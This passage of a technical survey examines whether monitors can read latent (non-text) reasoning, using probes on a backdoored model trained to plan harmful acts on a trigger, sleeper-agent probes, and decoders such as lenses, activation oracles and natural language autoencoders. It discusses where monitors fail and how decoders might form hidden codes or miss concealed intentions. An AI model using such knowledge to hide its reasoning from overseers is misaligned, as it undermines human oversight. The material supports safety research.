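The last two columns disagree, though they should match. At the sixth step, Ramjee's appendix reports 563 armed chains caught and 83 baseline chains wrongly flagged, which gives 74.0% accuracy, but the main results report 58.3%. The AUROC of 0.651 also seems too low, since those counts would normally imply at least 0.74. Both sets of figures show a steady decline, but its size is uncertain. The discrepancy is smaller at the first step, where the probe caught 88.7% of armed chains and flagged 9.4% of baseline chains.

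### Ramjee's interpretation: plan, then suppress

Ramjee thinks the model plans something harmful in its early latent steps and then suppresses the plan as it settles on a moral action. The evidence comes from the probes and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Conditions compared | Step 1 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed and release | 0.9987 | 0.9948 |
| Armed and baseline | 0.9952 | 0.9991 |
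| Baseline and release | 0.9948 | 0.9940 |
| Baseline and control | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The armed chains start closer to release and end closer to baseline. The differences are all tiny but consistent across steps. Ramjee connects the pattern to Hao and colleagues' disputed view that Coconut's latent steps work as a search, in which early steps explore many options and later ones commit to a path. Ramjee also suggests that late latent steps increasingly encode the final answer, which is the same for armed and baseline chains.

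If this is right, a monitor should concentrate on the earliest latent steps and score each one separately, because averaging lets the later steps dilute the signal. A probe trained and tested on the average of all six steps had a transfer AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.951 for the first step alone. Averaging token scores over a long prompt causes the same problem, but here six vectors are enough to cause it.

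### Or a fading trace of the trigger?

Ramjee's design rules out O as a clue, but not T. In both training and testing, T appears in the prompt of every chain the probe should flag and in no other chain's prompt. A text search for T would therefore separate armed from baseline prompts perfectly, without using any activations, and the probe could also succeed just by detecting T. This objection is an inference from the design, and Ramjee reports no experiment that tests it.

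The decline across steps also fits this explanation. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes the first latent step as the model's top activation at the marker that begins the latent stretch. The model computes it from the prompt alone, before feeding any latent step back in. So the probe works best before the chain has really begun, when the model has most recently processed the prompt. The model could do some planning in that single pass through the layers, but it could also do something much simpler and copy forward the fact that T is present.

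The cosine similarities are also inconclusive. At the first step, the two conditions with T resemble each other, and so do the two without it. By the sixth, the three conditions that lead to moral actions resemble one another. This pattern could arise without any plan or suppression if early steps mostly encoded the triggers and late steps mostly encoded the coming action.

One of Ramjee's results counts against the crudest version of the objection, that T changes the latent steps only because it adds a token to the prompt. Adding O alone barely changes them. The model seems to carry T forward because T mattered in training. But carrying forward the fact that T is present involves much less reasoning than working out how Jack could cheat his friend.

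Similar mistakes have occurred with text-based models. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when probes are trained on examples where a model is expected to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the data can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Deceptive examples separate the two, whereas in Ramjee's experiment T and the armed label coincide in the test as well.

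The way the sixth-step probe was trained gives a second reason to doubt that the model suppresses anything. By that step, release and control chains are about to produce different actions, so the probe can separate them by detecting the action, which doesn't help distinguish armed chains from baseline ones. The armed state might still be present in a direction that the probe didn't need for separating release from control. Training a probe directly on armed and baseline chains would show how much of a difference remains, but not whether that difference was a plan or a memory of T.

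### Keeping the trigger constant

The best control would compare chains that all contain a trigger but differ in whether the model is armed. Ramjee's data allow a rough version. In the release condition, 124 of the 1,000 test scenarios still produced a moral output, so by Ramjee's definition those scenarios weren't armed even with T in the prompt. One could check whether, among all 1,000 chains labeled armed, the probe gives lower scores to those 124. A probe that had only learned to detect T would have an AUROC of about 0.5. However, if the judge, GPT-4o, errs equally often in both directions, its error rate suggests that more than half of those 124 moral verdicts are mistakes, which would hide all but a strong effect.

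A cleaner experiment would retrain the model with a second arming trigger, U, and make the effect of each trigger depend on the topic:

| | Family scenario | Work scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with T | Armed | Harmless |
| Prompt with U | Harmless | Armed |

Neither the trigger nor the topic alone would then predict whether a chain was armed. A linear probe that detected the two separately could not combine them to do better than chance, since any weights that raised the scores in one armed cell would lower them in the other. If the probe still worked, the model must have combined the trigger and the topic into something like an armed state. The experiment would not show whether that state contained a plan, but a monitor could use it to predict behaviour that the output does not show. Ramjee's model took about 8 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so the experiment would take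 little compute.

A probe can also be trained without the triggers. Anthropic did this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which studied text models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The probes were trained on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, and predicted when the models would misbehave with AUROCs above 0.99. The test prompts contained triggers, but the probes had not seen them in training. For MoralChain, one could train a probe on activations from written moral and immoral reasoning without T or O, then test it on armed latent steps. Success would be much better evidence than the existing transfer result, though a failure would be hard to interpret because latent steps may encode the same content differently from text.

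### How far the result extends

Even if the probe does detect harmful reasoning, Ramjee's figures don't show that it would make a usable alarm. The lowest false-positive rate in the error counts is 8.3%. Ramjee gives no recall figure for a stricter threshold, and it can't be derived from the AUROC of 0.951.

The misalignment is also unusually easy to find because Ramjee trained it into the model and used the same token to trigger it every time. A model that developed harmful aims by itself might not produce such a consistent signal, and Luikham's comparison of instructed and spontaneous lies in a text model gives some reason to expect subtler traces. Ramjee acknowledges this limitation and adds that larger models might spread the relevant information more widely across their activations. The harmful acts in MoralChain are broken promises and social lies, whereas a safety monitor must also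 detect sabotage carried out over many actions. The experiment covers only Coconut, so its results might not hold for CODI or recurrent-depth models such as Huginn.

### Later probes on CODI and looped models

Ferreira and colleagues studied versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained with CODI and with SIM-CoT, a variant that adds a decoder during training so that each latent step encodes one written step. They used probes to detect reliance on a hint rather than harmful intent. The hint was the correct answer to a question, presented as the user's opinion, for example "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

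This design avoids the problem with T because the hint is present in every case the monitor scores, so a probe that only detected the hint would perform at chance. The released CODI model was worse at maths with the hint, so the researchers trained it further until it usually followed the hint. Their main probe combines activations from several layers and gives more weight to some answer tokens than others. The table gives its average AUROC on the original type of question and on a different dataset for the same task.

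| Model | Maths: original | Maths: new dataset | Question answering: original | Question answering: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written chain of thought | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Latent reasoning made little difference on maths, but on question answering the probes for CODI and SIM-CoT transferred much worse than the others. The first row suggests that the main probe isn't detecting reasoning, since it does at least as well on a model that doesn't reason before answering. When limited to the latent steps, the probe could still detect some reliance on the hint, though less on question answering than on maths.

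Question difficulty is another possible confound. When a model follows the hint almost every time, whether it "relied" on the hint depends mostly on whether it would have got the question wrong without it. A probe could then score well by detecting which questions the model finds hard. Comparing questions of similar difficulty would help to separate reliance on the hint from difficulty.

These results also complicate Ramjee's advice to watch the earliest steps. Reliance on a hint affects the answer, and Ferreira and colleagues' probes did best on the answer tokens. Ramjee's armed model gives an ordinary answer, so any evidence has to appear before the answer. Someone monitoring a model without knowing which kind of problem to expect would need to check both the earliest steps and the answer tokens.

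Linear probes on latent steps can also find information that the model has computed rather than copied from the prompt. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that probes on CODI recovered an intermediate value of a two-step calculation from all six latent steps. However, an intermediate number is far easier to define and label than an intention to deceive.

The available result for recurrent-depth models concerns harmful requests. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three versions of Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests with AUROCs of 0.960 to 0.982 after one loop and 0.982 to 0.989 after four. Because the harm is already in the user's prompt, this is little evidence about whether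 a probe could catch a harmful plan that the model forms during its loops.

Azizi and colleagues' results also suggest that a monitor should have a separate probe for each loop. They took the direction associated with refusing a request after four loops and used it to score activations from the first loop. AUROCs fell to between 0.880 and 0.966, below those of probes trained on the first loop. The information was already present in the first loop, but its direction changed in later loops.

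## How do decoders turn hidden vectors into text?

Decoders range from a single matrix multiplication to a pair of trained language models. The simplest ones return a ranked list of words for each activation. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders describe it without being given a question. The more fluent the output, the harder it is to tell how much of it came from the activation rather than the decoder. Researchers built nearly all of these methods for models that reason in text. The exception is the decoder in SIM-CoT, which is trained alongside a latent reasoning model.

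*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" to Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. To continue sensibly, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt. This section's example vector is the activation at the last token in layer 23, about two-thirds of the way up. The arithmetic below uses an invented vector with two entries, h = (4, 3), in its place.

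### Lenses

The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the top:

LogitLens(h) = W·norm(h)

W is the model's output matrix, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The result is the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers changed nothing. Suppose the row for "been" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). Without the rescaling, h = (4, 3) gives "been" a score of 4 and "spider" a score of 3, so "been" ranks first.

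Something similar happens in Gemma. In the lower layers that *J-Space* examined, the logit lens lists vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29, so the lens misses the spider at layer 23. Later layers add information, but they also change how the model encodes what it already has, and the output matrix fits only the final encoding.

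The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a linear map A for each layer, so that the scores W·norm(A·h) match the model's final output as closely as possible. This solves the encoding problem but trains the lens to predict the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that when a model reasons without writing out its steps, the lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. On the spider vector, it would probably list the word the model was about to write, which a monitor can read anyway.

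Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned map with a measurement of what the later layers do. If someone nudges an activation slightly, the top-layer activations at that position and all later ones shift in response. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this shift for very small nudges. The lens averages it over many positions and a thousand ordinary text prompts:

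J = average of ∂h_top,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h) = W·norm(J·h)

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens. In the two-entry example, suppose the later layers swap the two entries on average. Then J·h = (3, 4), so "spider" scores 4 and "been" scores 3. In Gemma, "Spiders" enters the list at layer 21, tops it from layer 22 to 24, and gives way to words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

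The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention spiders with what it is doing with the concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps the general tendency, so a readout doesn't prove that the model used the concept on a particular prompt. Proving that requires an intervention. *J-Space* describes one such test from the original paper, in which replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

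All three lenses produce single tokens, so a plan such as "report the wrong total if nobody checks" could appear at best as a few scattered words, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for short phrases. The lenses' readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Because a ranking always has a top entry, the lenses produce a list of words even for a vector with no readable content.

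Each of Coconut's latent steps is already a top-layer activation, so there are no later layers for a tuned or Jacobian lens to approximate, and the logit lens is the natural choice. But ordinary training pushes a top-layer activation to give the right next token a high score, whereas Coconut's training never applies the output matrix to a latent step, so the model could encode its work in some other way. The 30, 40 and 70 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on Carmen's problem show that the model sometimes keeps the encoding from ordinary training, perhaps because it started as a text model.

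### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. For the spider vector, the prompt might be "Layer 23: ? What animal is this about?"

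The oracle begins processing this prompt as ordinary text. After its second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector p at the placeholder:

p′ = p + |p|·v/|v|

The bars denote length. The formula rescales v to the length of p before adding it to p, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment. For example, if v = (4, 3), which has length 5, and p = (0, 10), the sum is (0, 10) + 10·(0.8, 0.6) = (8, 16). The oracle's remaining layers process this vector along with the question, and a good oracle would answer "A spider".

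To train it, the researchers need questions with known answers. They use about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | Chats in which the assistant has instructions to behave in a certain way | An answer to, for example, "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | Texts from seven existing datasets, such as film reviews | Yes or no to, for example, "Is this sentiment positive?" |
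| Context prediction | 1 to 20 consecutive tokens from web text or conversations | The 1 to 20 tokens before or after them |

The oracle can sometimes expose secrets, even though none of this teaches it to. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on Taboo models, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On another test, in which a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle led by only 59% to 52%.

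Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, revised the training method after finding that oracles often gave vague or invented answers. They blame the first kind of training question in particular. Many of those questions ask about details of a long prompt that the activation may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess. They replace them with questions written by a language model, which splits a chain of thought in two and asks about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

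They measured each change on AObench, their own set of tests, in which they adjust scores for chance:

| Change to the recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| New questions and answers only | 0.310 |
| Context prediction on the model's own chains of thought only | 0.274 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | About 0.025 higher |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | About 0.05 higher |
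| All changes, with stronger injection | 0.435 |

Bauer and colleagues call the capability gain marginal and emphasize instead that the answers are more specific and less often made up. They expect oracles to be especially useful for latent-reasoning models, but their experiments used Qwen3-8B, which reasons in text.

An oracle asked a fixed yes-or-no question works much like a probe, except that someone describes the property in words instead of collecting labelled examples. Its raw answers can be misleading. On one test of whether a model was telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle nearly always answered "No" and was 50% accurate. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up the distinction but needed a different threshold.

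The question can also bias the answer. An oracle asked "Is the model planning to deceive the user?" can generate a plausible answer about deception whatever the activation contains. This is one reason to build a decoder that works without questions.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild it so that the result resembles the original. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is text. Chalnev, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, compares this to translating from one language to another and back, which should roughly recover the original. The main obstacle to training a translator is that nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions, and this method doesn't need one.

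Anthropic researchers independently developed a similar method and applied it to much larger models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a verbalizer and a reconstructor that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and passes it through its lower layers, up to the layer the activation came from. It then applies a learned map to its own activation at the last token to produce ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

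The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so the example vector (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6). The two models then train together to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the average of |h − ĥ|² over many activations and explanations. If the reconstructor returned (0.6, 0.8) for that vector, the squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

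FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that returned the average activation for every text would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average error were 0.08 and the average squared distance from the mean were 0.32, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75.

Training from scratch doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and produces nonsense. The researchers first use supervised training on a substitute task. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation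 from the list. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The lists are one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and each receives a reward of −|h − ĥ|², so a smaller error gets a higher reward. Training makes the better explanations in each group more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and ends between 0.6 and 0.8.

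An explanation of the spider vector in the usual style might read, "Factual statement about an animal, identified by its web-spinning as a spider; a body part or a number should follow." That example is invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a real one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and decoded the activation at the line break. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The explanation also cited a header, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt.

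The researchers tested whether the "rabbit" in the explanation reflected the model's choice of rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the explanation had identified something that influenced the next line, although the intervention was far from precise.

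The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE continued to rise. To test the finished versions for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. More training could still push the models towards a code.

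### A decoder that learns alongside the reasoner

All the methods so far try to read activations from a model that has already finished training. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the latent reasoner to produce steps that a decoder can read, though its original purpose was to stabilize training. When Wei, Liu and colleagues gave Coconut more latent steps, training became unstable, and with five steps accuracy collapsed to 12.5%. The failed model's latent steps had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers in them, with almost no operations such as plus and minus.

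Their remedy is a second language model, with the same architecture as the reasoner, that tries to write out each reasoning step. It receives one latent step z_k and has to produce the corresponding written step, one token at a time:

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_k,t | z_k, earlier tokens of step k)

Here y_k,t is token t of written step k. The total loss is a weighted sum of L_step and the usual loss on the final answer. On Carmen's problem, the decoder must write 10 × 3 = 30 from the first latent step alone and 5 × 8 = 40 from the second. When it fails, an error signal that ordinary Coconut training lacks passes back through the decoder into the reasoner and changes how the reasoner forms z_k.

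The extra supervision also improved accuracy on grade-school maths, from 36.6% to 44.8% for Coconut on GPT-2 and from 52.7% to 56.1% for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Developers can discard the decoder after training, so the model runs as fast as before, or keep it to translate each latent step.

SIM-CoT changes the reasoning it makes readable. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI with and without SIM-CoT, tracking how far the latent vector moved from one step to the next. In ordinary Coconut, this distance jumped sharply around the third step, which they interpret as the model branching across several possible solutions. The jump disappeared with SIM-CoT. Branching is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, SIM-CoT made the chain easier to read partly by removing the parallel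 search that had made latent reasoning attractive.

The decoder was also trained only on solutions reduced to a series of equations, so it has learned to write equations. If a latent step also encoded an intention to misreport the total, the decoder would not have been trained to express that, and would probably still write 30 + 40 = 70. Training on a wider range of reasoning might help, but someone would first have to write out the hidden intentions.

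### How full is a full translation?

None of these decoders recovers the whole vector. The lenses return a few words, and an oracle covers only what it is asked about. Natural language autoencoders attempt the fullest description, but an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. They also discard the vector's length at the start.

An FVE of 0.75 means that a description accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the vectors, but not necessarily three-quarters of the meaning, because important content can take up very little of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues separated out the part of each activation that a small set of Jacobian-lens directions could represent. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. When they split the vectors for individual concepts in the same way, it held only 6% to 7% of the variance but had most of the influence on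 what the model reported. Swapping this part for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five highest-scoring outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. A description with an FVE of 0.75 leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss content like this entirely.

FVE is also a poor guide to how informative the text is. For Claude Opus 4.6, training after the initial supervised stage only raised accuracy on a set of classification questions from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

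The reconstruction loss can even fail to reward useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose an activation always has length one and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If μ is the average of the activations that fit an explanation, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2|μ|. With no explanation, the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also cancel out, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

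Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the correct direction, so the verbalizer now earns a reward for writing it. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

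A decoder's text can also be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. In one of Lek and colleagues' source texts, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation of the activation instead contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are all wrong, but the reconstructor can still learn from them that the text is about somebody's real name, which is probably enough to get close to the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims on the right topic hurt more than removing unrelated ones. The training therefore gives some reward for false details on the right topic.

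The two groups disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Neither group found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

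Some content may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger can't describe that trigger, even if a simpler method could detect it. They don't know how common this is.

### Text inversion

A decoder can also give a correct answer without reading the information the researcher was looking for. Suppose an oracle receives the spider vector and the question "How many legs does the animal have?" The vector almost certainly contains traces of the nearby words "spins" and "webs". The oracle could recover those words, infer that the animal is a spider and answer "eight", even if Gemma had not yet made that inference.

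*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion and attributes it to the oracle's training. Most of the training examples, about 600,000, involve predicting tokens near an activation, so the oracle is trained mainly to recover the surrounding text. A linear lens is much less prone to this problem because it can't carry out several steps of reasoning on the words it recovers.

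For a model that reasons in text, a decoder that only copies the context is redundant, since the monitor can read the text directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations quoted sentences from the context, but they argue that a complete copy is impossible because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. This limit wouldn't prevent a complete copy of Carmen's problem, which is short enough to fit into an explanation many times over.

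There is good evidence that decoders don't rely on text inversion alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on ordinary models, unchanged, to Taboo models with different secret words. Three models that had read the same text produced three different answers, which must reflect differences in the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model, which should cancel out much of what they share. The verbalizer recovered the secret word from the difference for most of the models. These experiments show that decoders can read more than the surrounding text, but not that they did so in any given case.

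With latent reasoning, the text surrounding the hidden vectors is mostly the question. A powerful decoder could recover Carmen's problem from the first latent step, solve it and write out 30, 40 and 70 in order, whether or not the model had reasoned that way. SIM-CoT's decoder could do some of this too, since it is a language model as large as the reasoner. A fluent translation of a correctly solved problem is therefore weak evidence of what the latent steps computed.

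Mistakes would be more informative. If the model miscalculated 5 × 8 as 45 and answered 75, a decoder that read the latent steps should output 45, whereas one that recovered the question and solved it again would output 40.

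## How much of a latent reasoning chain can be translated today?

When a small model correctly solves a short arithmetic problem in latent steps, the logit lens usually recovers enough numbers to reconstruct the solution. It does much worse on longer problems and on wrong answers. On logic puzzles there may be little to recover, because the models tend to give the same answer with no latent steps. Even a complete reconstructed solution may differ from the one the model used, so researchers also have to test whether changing a latent step changes the answer.

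### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with six latent steps. Their arithmetic problems come from GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K in which each problem has a written solution of one to eight equations. A second dataset supplies alternative solutions, giving a median of five per problem. They searched for these solutions using 1,194 test problems.

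The researchers applied the logit lens to every latent step and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows some results for Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, using Coconut on GPT-2.

| Vector | Top token | Also in the top ten | Role in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Answer marker | 3, 10, 30 | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
| Step 2 | 30 | 20, 300 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| Step 3 | End-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" | None |
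| Step 4 | Answer marker | 5, 8, 20 | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| Step 5 | 40 | 44, 4 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| Step 6 | Answer marker | 30, 332 | Input to 30 + 40 |
| After step 6 | 70 | 74, 370 | Result of 30 + 40 |

The last row is the activation that the model computes after reading step 6 and does not feed back.

To check all the problems this way, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search that starts from the answer. The last equation in Carmen's solution is 30 + 40 = 70, so the search looks for 30 and 40 in the lists before 70. It finds them, then looks for 5 and 8 before 40, and for 10 and 3 before 30. Every input appears before its result, so the search counts the solution as found. It ignores plus and times signs because the latent steps rarely contain them, so a reader would have to infer that 10 and 3 became 30 by multiplication.

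For correctly answered problems, the search found at least one known solution at these rates:

| Where the inputs may come from | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Latent steps only | 65% | 8–17% |
| Latent steps or the question | 93% | 65–71% |

Coconut on GPT-2 often copies the question's numbers into its latent steps, while the others mostly encode results. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, yogurts are sold at 4 for $5, and the model has to calculate how much he spends in 30 days. CODI's latent steps contain 60, the number of yogurts, and 15, the number of packs, but not the 2, 30 or 4 needed to calculate them.

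Letting the search take inputs from the question makes the test much easier, though it is reasonable because the model can read the question too. In a two-equation problem, the search then needs to find just one intermediate result somewhere in the lists. On GPT-2, Coconut's pass rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and CODI's fell from 85% to 20%.

To check for chance matches, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. The best of five random solutions turned up 2–8% of the time, so the lists don't contain enough numbers to match almost anything. However, most numbers in a random solution don't appear in the question, which makes it harder to match than the real one. A stricter control would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen.

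The search can also miss readable reasoning. In a problem about three people's crabs, the known solution first adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's latent steps contained 36 and 46 but not 76, apparently because it added all three numbers at once. That is a valid solution, but the search rejected it.

For wrong answers, the search found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. Part of the drop comes from the method, because the search can succeed only if the correct answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the answer position, which was true for about half of the wrong answers. The search also looks for the solution the model should have used, which may not be the one it did use. In one problem, Bailey gets a $5 weekly allowance for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she started with. The model answered 140 instead of 60. Its latent steps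 contained 40 and then 140, so it seems to have added the allowance instead of subtracting it. A person reading the lists could spot this mistake, even though the correct solution scored lower.

Coconut on GPT-2 answered only about a third of the problems correctly. The search found a correct solution for roughly half of all problems, counting both those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. This model had the best results on correctly answered problems.

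### Recovering a solution without knowing it in advance

A monitor would not have a list of correct solutions to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining. It proposes equations and then tests them by changing the question. To propose them, it treats the highest-scoring whole number at each latent step as the result of an equation, and lists every way of producing that number from numbers in the question, earlier results and other decoded numbers.

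Their worked example uses CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, and the question asks for that total. The top number at the third latent step is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers changed one number in the question at a time and decoded the same step again:

| Change to the question | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | Decoded |
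|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only the first equation fits all three results. The actual procedure tests each equation with three changes to that equation's own inputs, so for 22 − 5 it replaced the last change with one from 22 to 21. The equation passed that test too. The method then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth step and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. It assembled the full solution by working backwards from 390.

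The researchers tried this on 460 problems in which every number was unique and fitted into a single token. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining recovered a solution in 93% of cases when each equation had to pass one of its three tests, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the wrong equation for 17 also passes one test. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

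Changing the question shows that a decoded number depends on the inputs in the expected way, which is much stronger evidence than finding the number once. But it doesn't show the order in which the model worked. In the medals example, the top number at the second latent step was already 39, one step before 17 appeared. Changing 22 to 23 in the question changed this early number to 41, the correct new total for Ali and Izzy. The model seems to have worked out much of the sum while reading the question. Forward chaining discarded the early 39 because it found no equation that produced it, so the sequence it returned was tidier than the latent steps themselves.

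### Longer calculations in CODI

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used a more artificial task to find out how many intermediate results a CODI model keeps. The model, a very small transformer with three layers, starts with the first number in a list. For each later number, it multiplies its running total by that number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 3, 7, 4, it calculates 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 and then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

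When the list required two calculations, the logit lens recovered the intermediate value (22 in this example) from all six latent steps, with average probabilities ranging from 0.36 to 0.71. With three calculations, it recovered both intermediate values. With four or more, it recovered only the last one or two, even when the list required 31. Varying the number of latent steps between 1 and 20 did not reliably lengthen the readable chain.

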